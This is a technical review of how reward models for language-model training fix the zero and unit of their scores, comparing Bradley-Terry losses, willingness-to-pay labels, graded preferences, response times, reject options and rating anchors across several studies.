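If only the order of the scores matters, the Bradley-Terry loss isn't necessary. Sun and colleagues propose an ordinary classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. Its predicted log odds of winning serve as the score. In simulations with reward models in place of human annotators, they used each trained model to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifiers did better overall and were more robust to wrong labels, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

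Such a classifier has a weakness when selecting across prompts, because each comparison within a prompt produces one winner and one loser. Half of the answers win whether the prompt is easy or hard, so a network that fitted the labels perfectly would give both kinds of prompt the same average score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a similar model, a regression on 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rejected one. At 1.7 billion parameters, only 13% of the variance in its HelpSteer2 scores lay between prompts, the lowest share of any version they trained at that size. The answers it selected on HelpSteer had an average rating of 3.05, about the same as with Bradley-Terry training and well below the 3.22 with correct targets.

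### Comparisons between answers to different prompts

The direct remedy is to compare answers to different prompts, which ties the prompts' offsets together. Sun and colleagues recommend this because it should also reduce labelling errors. They assume that annotators choose the better answer with probability σ(β |Δr|), where Δr is the difference in true reward and β measures the annotators' skill. Answers to different prompts usually differ more in quality than two answers to the same prompt, so annotators should make fewer mistakes.

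Suppose the rewards of answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution with variance s², and the prompts' average rewards follow another with variance t². The difference in reward between two answers has variance 2s² if they answer the same prompt, and 2s² + 2t² if they answer two random prompts. When t² equals s², pairing answers across prompts therefore has the same effect as doubling s². Sun and colleagues calculate that doubling β²s² from 1 to 2 raises the share of pairs that annotators label correctly from 67.5% to 72.5%, so pairing across prompts gives the same gain when β²s² is 1. Their theorem shows that pairing across prompts also raises accuracy for other symmetric distributions with a single peak.

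The experiments used six language models and two of Anthropic's preference datasets, on helpfulness and harmlessness. Each reward model was trained on 40,000 simulated comparisons, either between answers to the same prompt or between answers to randomly paired prompts. Those trained on comparisons between prompts were better at picking the best of 500 answers. The advantage was largest when the two answers to each prompt were of similar quality. When the two answers were instead the best and worst of ten, comparisons between prompts brought little benefit but did no clear harm.

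These experiments don't show that the resulting scores are comparable between prompts, because best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt. The annotator was also a reward model, so its verdict on a poem versus career advice depended on its own offsets, and the simulation treated such comparisons as no harder than those within a prompt. A person might find it much harder to judge whether a poem is better as a poem than a piece of advice is as advice. If people's judgments of such pairs are noisier than the formula assumes, the gain in accuracy could disappear, although the comparisons would still constrain the offsets.

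## Studies of human raters: how much better one answer is

A policy in training often gets worse on one prompt as it improves on another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how much better one answer is than the other on each prompt, which ordinary preference data don't record.

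Suppose two models answer three prompts. Model A corrects dangerous medical advice on one, and model B has slightly better style on the other two. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, model A is much better overall. Asking more raters may not help, because correcting an obvious spelling error could win just as large a share of the votes as correcting the medical advice.

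### Two developers with the same labels

Whitfill and Slocum turn this into an impossibility theorem about one person's preferences over whole language models, taking that person to be the developer. They prove that no training method that receives only which answer was preferred in each comparison can always find the model the developer likes best, however many comparisons it gets.

The proof needs only two models that differ on two prompts. Suppose model A gives better advice about a drug dose and model B writes a better birthday poem. A developer who runs a health service prefers model A, and one who sells greeting cards prefers model B. Both agree that A's advice and B's poem are the better answers, so they label every comparison the same way. A training method that uses only the labels must return the same model to both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model. The theorem covers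 both DPO and ordinary RLHF. It shows that such a method fails for some preferences, but not how often it fails in practice.

A companion result gives the information that would be enough. Suppose that the developer's preferences over models satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility theory. Then some reward function r exists for which the developer always prefers the model with the higher total

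Σₓ Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y)

and another reward function r′ represents the same preferences if and only if

r′(x, y) = a r(x, y) + b(x)

where a is a positive number and b can be any function of the prompt. The term b(x) is the free offset again, and it never affects which model is best. The unit a, however, has to be the same for every prompt.

### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum propose money as the common unit. Their raters picked the better of two answers and then entered the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the worse one. At any higher price, they would rather keep the money and accept the worse answer. Training fits the margin to the stated amount w:

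loss = [r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − w]²

The ordinary loss on a single label keeps falling as the margin grows, but this loss rises again once the margin exceeds w. The offset still cancels. Replacing r with DPO's implicit reward gives cardinal direct preference optimisation (CDPO). Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximising a reward fitted this way yields the developer's favourite model if the data cover every pair of answers and an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person paying it.

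Five raters, some undergraduates and some experienced freelancers, gave more than 25,000 of these judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH data. They reported that naming an amount made each label take roughly 6% to 10% longer. To put the raters on one scale, Whitfill and Slocum divided each rater's amounts by their standard deviation. They also tried asking for values relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of sums of money, and the dataset includes both kinds of label.

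Two of the labels illustrate the range. On a question about common data structures, where the rejected answer was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", the better answer got a value of 6.34. On a question about the term "nuclear family", where both answers were accurate but one was more formal and informative, the better answer got 0.13. These values are sensible, but choice frequencies would probably have put the two pairs in the same order, since hardly anyone would choose an error message. A trivial difference that everyone notices, such as the spelling error, would better show whether the values differ from choice frequencies.

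Whitfill and Slocum also tested whether training on the amounts helps to predict the amounts on held-out pairs. CDPO's squared error was 56% lower than that of DPO, which was trained only on the direction of each preference. The amounts therefore contain a signal that a network can learn. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because CDPO is trained to minimize this error, while the size of DPO's margins depends on β and on the length of training. DPO's margins could rank the pairs perfectly by importance and still have a large squared error if their unit were wrong, so a correlation would have been a fairer test.

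They also argue against the Bradley-Terry model on the grounds that the amounts have thinner tails than a logistic distribution. This argument is weaker, because the model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgements of one pair but allows any distribution of strengths across different pairs.

### Three training experiments

The most direct experiment used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could judge each model as a whole. The raters compared the answers to each prompt, stated their payments, and said which model they preferred overall. DPO and CDPO then each produced a mixture of the two models from the labels for the individual prompts. A mixture counted as correct if it gave more weight to the model the rater preferred overall.

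In 401 cases, CDPO was correct 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. They disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO got 44 right and DPO 16. (These add up to more than 48 because either choice counts as right when the rater likes both models equally.) This is good evidence that stated amounts help to predict trade-offs between prompts, but two features of the design may exaggerate the benefit. A rater who has just priced three improvements may simply add up the prices when asked about the whole model, and Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results.

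A simulation then tested full-scale training, with a reward model instead of human raters scoring pairs of answers to a broad set of chat and reasoning prompts. DPO used only the sign of each score difference, while CDPO used the difference itself. Both trained the same version of Mistral 7B. CDPO's average gain in reward over the starting model was 50% larger than DPO's, and CDPO did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Its advantage was concentrated on pairs with medium and large score differences. However, the score differences contained no human error, and the same reward model also graded the results, so the simulation shows what CDPO could gain under ideal conditions.

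The last experiment repeated the training with the human data. In the table, all rows but the last give accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Test | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs weighted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
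| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO does better on substance and worse on style, as expected if it gives up small improvements to secure large ones. But an accuracy of 51% is barely above chance, and the results vary a lot with β, the strength of the KL penalty. Overall accuracy was 50% for DPO and 65% for CDPO when β was 0.01, and 34% for both when β was 0.25. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the difference there amounts to about ten wins. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods were within half a percentage point of each other. The human-data experiment fits the theory but would be weak evidence without the other two.

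### What a stated price leaves out

The raters never had to pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005), which compared stated and actual payments in 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.35, much lower than the factor of two or three that many people assumed, but some studies had far higher ratios. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) reviews 77 studies and finds an average overstatement of 21%. It also finds that asking people directly, as Whitfill and Slocum did, is more accurate than inferring a price.

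If everyone overstated every amount by 21%, it would do no harm, because it would only change the unit a. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found that people overstate more for products of higher value. Suppose one large correction is worth $10 and six small improvements are worth $2 each, or $12 in total. If raters price the small improvements correctly but overstate the correction by 30%, it appears to be worth $13, and training wrongly favors it over the six improvements.

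The raters were also pricing answers to questions that other people had asked, a problem that studies of consumer goods don't address. A correct drug dose may be worth a great deal to the patient but nothing to a rater who doesn't take the drug, unless the rater imagines being the patient.

A dollar also matters more to some raters than to others. Dividing the amounts by each rater's standard deviation removes the effect of wealth, but it also removes real differences in how much people care about the quality of answers. The theorem covers only one person's preferences, so it doesn't settle how to combine raters. In the Pell Grant example, payments could show that a minority gains far more than the majority loses, but the students who most need the grant are also the least able to pay to read about it.

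The impossibility theorem assumes that labels contain no noise. Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy choices reveal how much better one answer is than another if the noise has a known form. A developer with many judgements of each pair, and good reason to think raters are equally noisy on every prompt, could therefore estimate these differences despite the theorem. Whitfill and Slocum reply that real datasets usually have one label per pair, and that how often raters choose an answer doesn't measure how much the difference matters.

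Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score margin of 7 means that about one rater in 1,100 chooses the worse answer. With a margin of 14, it is about one in 1.2 million. A developer would therefore need an impractical number of judgements to tell an important improvement from one twice as important.

Pooling different people's choices brings back the problem in the Pell Grant example. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that even exact choice probabilities avoid this problem only if the probability of choosing an answer rises linearly with its advantage, because the average probability then corresponds to the average advantage. The logistic curve flattens out, so someone who gains a great deal from an answer adds hardly more to the average probability than someone who gains a moderate amount.

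### Ratings and graded preferences on the same answers

Developers can ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer without mentioning money. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both ratings and graded preferences on the same answers. Raters first scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other, which the team coded as 1, 2 or 3. Raters couldn't declare a tie, but they could mark both answers as invalid.

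Raters agreed only moderately on how much better one answer was. Their weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The team had at least three judgements for most pairs. They kept the three most similar judgements for a pair and averaged them, dropping the pair if even these were far apart or if their average rounded to zero. Kappa rose to 0.88, partly because this procedure is designed to discard disagreement. About 7,100 pairs remained.

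The graded preferences mostly matched the helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons therefore picked up differences too small to show on a five-point scale.

The grades don't solve the problem of trade-offs between prompts. Raters were told to choose "much better" whenever one answer was correct and the other wasn't, so a correct answer gets a 3 whether the other answer has a wrong date in a pub quiz or a wrong drug dose. The procedure also doesn't make a 3 worth three times as much as a 1, which is Whitfill and Slocum's objection to scales of this kind.

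### Three ways to use a grade

With m for the grade, Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with two variants:

margin loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m)

scaled loss = −m log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Meta introduced the margin loss for Llama 2. It subtracts the rater's grade of how much better one answer is from the difference between the two answers' scores, so the scores must be further apart before the loss becomes small. Wang and colleagues propose a scaled loss, which multiplies the loss by the grade instead, so a "much better" label counts as much as three identical comparisons.

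| Model's margin | Grade | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the second row, the model's scores for the two answers already differ by 3 points, but the gradient of the margin loss is still as large as that of the ordinary loss when the scores are equal. The scaled loss has its largest gradient in the bottom row, where the model gives a much higher score to the answer that raters consider much worse.

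Weighting can also reverse a preference. Suppose that a network can't tell a group of similar pairs apart, and that 60% of the labels slightly favour plain answers while 40% strongly favour detailed ones. Training with the ordinary loss gives plain answers a margin of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The scaled loss gives slight preferences a weight of 1 and strong ones a weight of 3, so the margin becomes log(0.6/1.2) = −0.69, which favours detailed answers. The scores then reflect both how common and how strong the preferences are, and the weights 1, 2 and 3 determine how much strength counts relative to frequency.

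Wang and colleagues trained every version from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and tested it on RewardBench. They also trained a regression model, which predicts the helpfulness rating of a single answer. They then used this model as a starting point for further training on preferences.

| Training | From the language model | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
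| Ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin loss | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled loss | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression and the scaled loss did about equally well, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the label format matters little as long as training uses the strength of preferences. Training on ratings first and graded preferences second gave the best result, while the reverse order scored only 92.2. Extrapolating the best model's weights further in the direction the second stage had moved them raised its score to 94.1.

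This is the best-matched comparison of the two formats, but the differences are small, and the team picked each model's checkpoint by its RewardBench score. The scaled loss scored higher than the ordinary loss on safety and difficult chat, but lower on reasoning (96.0 against 97.9). A model could score 100 on RewardBench even if its margins were unrelated to how much the difference between two answers mattered.

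The effect on policies was even smaller. When the team used the three losses in DPO, the policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Whitfill and Slocum's improvement on the same benchmark may therefore depend on their unlimited scale or be due to chance.

*GOPO* (2026) takes the opposite approach to the uncertain unit of reward scores. It trains the policy on the ranks of answers and ignores the size of their scores. Training therefore does not rely on differences that the comparisons never measured but, like normalising scores within a group, this method does not settle the trade-offs that payments were meant to settle.

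### Agreement, hesitation and response time

When raters say how strongly they prefer an answer, their ratings help predict whether they will choose it again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. A Bradley-Terry margin already measures something close to this stability.

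*ResponseRank* compares several signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a human dataset with four judgements for each pair of answers, along with stated preference strengths and the time each rater took. The method uses a signal only to sort comparisons from strongest to weakest, then trains the reward model so that its margins follow this order. It can sort each rater's judgements separately, so that a fast rater's times aren't compared with a slow rater's.

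Agreement among the four raters worked best, improving the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over ordinary training. Stated strength of preference added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and response time did not help. Agreement is a form of choice frequency, the measure that Whitfill and Slocum reject. But the results don't conflict, because the benchmark tests whether a model picks the right answer to a prompt, and frequency may help with that without measuring how much better that answer is.

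The failure of response times is disappointing because there are good theoretical reasons to use them. People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) proves that response times can reveal which option someone prefers without any assumption about the distribution of noise, provided the times meet a simple condition.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, apply the idea to reward models. They use a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one answer builds up at a rate d, the difference in reward, with random fluctuations along the way. The person decides when the evidence reaches +1 or −1. This gives

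P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(2d)

average time = tanh(d) / d

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off at 1 for large d. The choice probabilities are those of a Bradley-Terry model with a margin of 2d. For the margins of 7 and 14 considered earlier, the probabilities are practically identical, but the average times are 0.29 and 0.14. The stronger preference takes half as long. If Y is 1 when the person chooses the first answer and −1 otherwise, dividing the average of Y by the average time gives exactly d.

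Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the error of estimates based on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards, but only polynomially when response times are added. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly argues that a model can't always adapt to new people from examples of their choices alone, but can if the examples include response times.

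These results depend on measuring the time people spend deciding, but Sawarni and colleagues generated all the response times in their experiments from the drift-diffusion model itself. A person judging two long answers spends much of the time reading, and MultiPref's raters also had to fill in categories and justifications, which may have hidden any relation between time and strength of preference. The unit still depends on how much evidence people wait for before deciding. If the threshold rises from 1 to some larger number a, the same division gives d/a instead of d. Raters who are more careful with medical questions than with poems would therefore make medical improvements look smaller than they are.

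Chittepu (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, suggests asking which of two preferences is stronger. A rater might see the corrected drug dose and the corrected spelling side by side and say which correction matters more, without having to say by how much. If the two pairs come from different prompts, the answer directly constrains the relative units of the two prompts' scores, which ordinary comparisons leave open. The method improved on DPO variants that use other margins, but its labels came from existing scores or a language model. Whether people can make these judgements consistently is still unknown.

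## Ratings and reject options: giving the scale a zero

In an ordinary comparison, a rater who finds both answers useless still has to pick one, and the label looks the same as it would if both were excellent. When every candidate is bad, a best-of-n system trained on such labels therefore still returns one, and the scores don't show that it should have returned none. To learn whether an answer is good enough, developers have to ask raters something other than which answer is better.

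### A third choice for the rater

Economists' models of choice often include an outside option, which lets people choose none of the alternatives. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add one to preference data by letting raters reject all the answers instead of choosing one.

Write q(x, y) for an answer's quality as raters perceive it and C(x) for the value of rejecting everything. The rater's impression of each option, including rejection, is its value plus noise, and the rater takes the option that makes the best impression. If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution of standard size (the difference between two such terms follows the logistic curve), then

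P(yᵢ chosen) = e^q(x, yᵢ) / [e^C(x) + e^q(x, y₁) + … + e^q(x, yₙ)]

Dividing top and bottom by e^C(x), and writing r(x, y) = q(x, y) − C(x), gives

P(yᵢ chosen) = e^r(x, yᵢ) / [1 + e^r(x, y₁) + … + e^r(x, yₙ)]

P(all rejected) = 1 / [1 + e^r(x, y₁) + … + e^r(x, yₙ)]

Rejection now has a score of zero, and the 1 in the denominator is its exponential. Taking the ratio of the two probabilities gives

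r(x, yᵢ) = log P(yᵢ chosen) − log P(all rejected)

An answer's score is the log odds of choosing it over rejecting everything. Adding a constant to all the answers' scores would change these odds, so the data determine the offset.

Suppose two answers have qualities of 4 and 2. The table shows what raters do if rejecting both is worth 3 to them and if it is worth 6.

| Value of rejecting | Scores | Choose first | Choose second | Reject both |
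|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 and −1 | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% |
| 6 | −2 and −4 | 11.7% | 1.6% | 86.7% |

Among the raters who choose an answer, 88% choose the first in both rows, so ordinary comparisons could not tell the two situations apart.

The training step is different too. In the first row, if a rater rejects both answers, a step of size one lowers the first score by 0.67 and the second by 0.09. If the rater chooses the first answer, its score rises by 0.33 and the second score falls by 0.09. Both steps change the average of the two scores, which an ordinary comparison leaves unchanged.

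Developers need to keep the rejections in the data, in their true proportion. HelpSteer2-Preference, however, dropped the pairs in which raters marked both answers as invalid. If raters reject 20% of the sets and a developer copies the rejections until they make up half of the data, every score falls by log 4, or about 1.4 points. Answers that most raters would accept could then score below zero.

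### Acceptable for this prompt

Rho and Lee expect C(x) to vary, because people tolerate small errors in a creative text but not in a factual answer. The network learns only the difference between q and C. Suppose a historical date has a quality of 5 against a threshold of 4.5, and a limerick has a quality of 3 against a threshold of 1. The limerick scores 2 and the date scores 0.5. These scores are right for deciding whether to show each answer to a user, but they would give the wrong order to a developer who wants the best answers from a mixed pool, judged by one standard of quality for all prompts.

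The threshold also depends on what raters think happens after a rejection. *Decision Conflict, Choice Deferral and Power Logit* (2020) notes that in economic models, the analyst cannot observe what the outside option is worth to the person choosing. A rater who expects a human expert to take over has less reason to accept a mediocre answer than one who expects no answer at all, so the instructions need to specify what follows a rejection.

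The assumption of independent noise causes another difficulty. If every answer scores −2, the formula predicts that raters reject a set of two 79% of the time but a set of eight only 48% of the time, because each extra answer is another chance for noise to make an answer seem acceptable. Real raters are unlikely to become more accepting when shown eight near copies of the same bad answer. Rho and Lee call the assumption a tolerable approximation and say that similar answers would need a richer model of the noise. Showing one answer at a time avoids the problem, since raters then judge only whether that answer is acceptable, and the probability that they accept it is σ(r).

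### False acceptances

Rho and Lee tested the method with simulated raters. A 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma continued the openings of film reviews. A sentiment classifier provided the true quality of each text on a scale from −1 to 1, with values above 0 for text more likely to be positive than not. Rejection was worth 0 on every prompt. For each choice, the simulation added Gumbel noise to the values of two continuations and of rejection, then recorded which option had the highest total. The noise was large relative to the scale, so even a continuation with the top score of 1 would beat rejection only 73% of the time. The reward model was trained on 10,000 of these choices.

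With one sample per prompt, 104 unacceptable continuations scored above zero. With the best of 32 samples, 210 did, even though the average true quality went up. On a hard prompt nearly every sample is bad, and more samples give more chances for a bad one to score above zero by mistake. If each bad answer has a 5% chance of this, at least one of 32 bad answers will score above zero 81% of the time.

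A stricter cut-off for larger samples counters this. Let F(s) be the share of answers to hard prompts that score s or less. The cut-off τ for n samples solves

F(τ)ⁿ = F(0)

If F(0) is 95%, the cut-off for 32 samples must exceed 99.84% of those scores. In the experiment, the cut-off rose from 0.26 for 4 samples to 0.75 for 32. The system draws 16 answers and stops if the best one passes the cut-off for 16. Otherwise it draws 16 more and applies the cut-off for 32. If no answer passes, it can decline to reply. A faster setting keeps the cut-off at zero throughout.

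| Method | Unacceptable but passed | Acceptable but failed | Share of acceptable answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, cut-off at zero | 210 | 74 | 95.4% |
| Two batches of 16, rising cut-off | 63 | 548 | 65.7% |
| Two batches of 16, cut-off at zero | 225 | 73 | 95.4% |

The full counts add up to 2,000 for each method, although the paper describes 1,000 test prompts. The rising cut-off removed 70% of the false acceptances, but it also rejected about three good answers for every bad one it stopped. The fast setting cut the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds.

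All three rows use the same reward model, so the 70% measures the effect of a stricter cut-off, not of the rejection labels. The labels supply the zero from which the cut-off is measured. The simulated raters had the same threshold on every prompt, which real raters won't, so the effect of varying thresholds remains untested. Prompts on which the reward model overrates every answer are also untested. They would never enter the calibration, because the model's own scores for 150 sampled answers to each prompt determined which prompts counted as hard.

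### Reference answers

Developers can also set a zero without asking raters anything new, by shifting the scores so that reference answers average zero, as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries and OpenAI did for InstructGPT. This keeps the scores in a convenient range for reinforcement learning, but it subtracts the same number from every score, so the offsets between prompts don't change. Suppose the reference answers to two prompts score 6 and −2. Their average is 2, so after the shift they score 4 and −4. A new answer with a shifted score of 0 is then 4 points worse than the reference on the first prompt and 4 points better on the second.

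Subtracting each prompt's own reference score does more:

r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)

Subtracting the reference's score gives a margin, so the offset cancels and comparisons can determine the result. Zero means "as good as the reference". Reading the margin as quality on a common scale assumes that the references are equally good on all prompts. If they aren't, subtracting their scores also removes real differences between prompts, as in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's centring test.

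The baseline in reinforcement learning is often the average score of the policy's own answers, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. This zero moves during training, so the same answer may be above average early on and below average later.

### Labels for single answers

Asking raters to grade each answer on a fixed scale ties its score to something outside the set of candidates. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* does this with three quality levels. Its network keeps the output layer that predicts tokens, and uses the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 as a distribution over ratings. The probability that answer A is preferred to answer B is the probability that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. Comparisons alone still don't fix where answers fall on this scale, since ratings of 9 and 8 fit a preference as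 well as ratings of 2 and 1. So some of the training pairs also have quality labels, and training pushes the ratings of bad answers towards 1 to 3, normal ones towards 4 to 6 and good ones towards 7 to 9.

Experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad answers to test the model. Even the version trained without quality labels mostly rated the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below. The comparisons didn't require that, so it presumably comes from the criteria in the prompt and from what the pretrained network associates with high and low digits. Training with the labels moved the ratings to between 7 and 9 for the good answers and between 1 and 3 for the bad ones. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. Its RewardBench accuracy also fell, from 91.3% to 88.9%, which the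 paper attributes to coarse, largely AI-generated labels. The 200 answers are also an easy test because they are extreme cases, while most decisions about a threshold concern answers in the middle.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, get their labels from what users write next in real conversations with chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% contained no verdict on the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% positive. A language model sorted the messages into levels of satisfaction, and the team dropped most of the neutral ones. That left 186,000 answers with labels from 1 (the user rejects the answer) to 4 (the user is explicitly satisfied). The network predicts the probability that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is

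r = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3)

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6.

User satisfaction is a natural anchor, but users also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request. The team corrected 572 such labels. Without the corrections, the smaller model's accuracy on pairs where refusing was right dropped from 90.4% to 28.5%, so these labels largely determined which side of the scale refusals fell on.

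Peng and colleagues also directly tested whether scores are comparable between prompts. They took 948 answers from different conversations and measured how often a well-received answer outscored a badly received one. WildReward did clearly better than models trained on comparisons. However, the test favours WildReward because the labels come from the same source and nearly the same procedure as its training data. A network could also do well by learning which topics lead people to say thank you. And some labels don't come from users, because the labelling model was allowed to use its own view of the answer when a message was unclear.

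### Judges that write before they score

A generative judge is a language model that writes an assessment of an answer and then a score. Many such judges compare two answers at a time. Comparing every pair among 100 answers takes nearly 5,000 judgements, as the lay summary of *IRPM* points out, whereas scoring each one separately takes 100.

In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) train a judge to score single answers using only comparisons. For each pair, the judge writes four assessments of the preferred answer and four of the other, each ending in a score from 0 to 10. An assessment of the preferred answer gets a reward of 1 if its score is above the other answer's average, and −1 if not. An assessment of the other answer gets 1 if its score is below the preferred answer's average. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded assessments more likely.

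If the preferred answer gets 7, 8, 6 and 8, and the other gets 6, 7, 5 and 6, the averages are 7.25 and 6, so every assessment earns 1 except the one that gave the preferred answer a 6. Subtracting 4 from all eight scores leaves the rewards unchanged, so the training has the same free offset as Bradley-Terry training. Only the rubric in the prompt anchors the scores, by reserving 8 to 10 for excellent answers and anything below 1 for useless or dangerous ones. In explaining why the method works, Song and colleagues claim consistent scores only for ranking answers to a fixed prompt.

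A required margin also helps a little to fix the unit of the scale. If raters called an answer much better, its scores must exceed the other answer's average by more than one rubric point. A variant that used the Bradley-Terry probability as the reward collapsed because the judge kept widening the gap between scores after it had ranked the answers correctly.

On two benchmarks, the judge averaged 77.1%, a pairwise judge 77.7% and an ordinary reward model 71.6%, all built on the same 32-billion-parameter network and the same data. Writing the assessments takes time, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists higher latency as a general drawback of such judges. In reinforcement learning, Song and colleagues' judge took 210 seconds per training step and a pairwise judge took 560, while an ordinary reward model was faster than either.

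### Zero, unit or convention

Each of these methods fixes only part of the scale. The reject option sets a zero, but the unit still comes from the raters' noise, as in any Bradley-Terry model. Quality levels set boundaries, but the step from bad to normal is as large as the step from normal to good only because the developer chose to number the levels evenly. Payments fix the unit by setting how much a difference is worth, and they leave the zero free.

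| Anchor | What fixes the zero | What fixes the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Reject option | Raters' threshold for that prompt | Raters' noise |
| Average over all reference answers | Convention, one shift for all prompts | Nothing new |
| Reference answer to the same prompt | Quality of that reference | Raters' noise |
| Average of the policy's own answers | Convention, moves during training | Nothing new |
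| Quality or satisfaction levels | Boundaries between the levels | Convention, evenly spaced numbers |
| Judge with a rubric | Rubric, as the judge applies it | Rubric, as the judge applies it |
| Willingness to pay | Nothing | Money |
| Share of tests passed | No test passed | One test |

The last row is the cleanest case. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reads a prompt's average reward as a sign of its difficulty, and points out that this makes sense only if all prompts share a fixed range, as pass rates do. For a poem or a piece of career advice there are no tests to run. (Training on each prompt's average rating, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did, inherits its zero and unit from the rating scale.)

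### Do raters agree on where zero is?

The standard objection to ratings is that people use scales differently. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured this with 15 experts on Chinese painting, who each rated a set of works and also compared them. The experts' average ratings ran from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, though they didn't all judge the same paintings. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.795 when the paintings were ordered by comparisons and 0.697 when they were ordered by ratings. Comparisons still produced more agreement after the team equalised the number of judgements.

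People aren't consistent with themselves either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by 13.2 points and reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. These shifts are easily large enough to change which answers pass a fixed threshold. Greetings and harm are hard cases, because people may have no opinion about greetings and conflicting opinions about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that judgements of clear differences in quality are probably stable.

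Comparisons drift as well. When the raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons, they preferred the same answer only 68.0% of the time overall. Stiennon and colleagues worried that their raters' criteria would shift over the months of the project, so they included comparisons between human-written and baseline-model summaries in most batches. A change in how often the human-written summaries won would have revealed such a shift. This check can't detect raters becoming stricter, because the same summary still wins. Detecting that would require mixing in old answers and counting how often raters reject them.

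Replacing people with language models gives steadier ratings but doesn't settle where the zero is. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had several models mark the same 977 exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model gave 30 points more than human markers, and the harshest gave 189 fewer. Correlations, the usual way to evaluate judges, aren't affected by such differences in average score. The judges also compressed the scale, marking the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low, so no single correction for severity would fix both ends.

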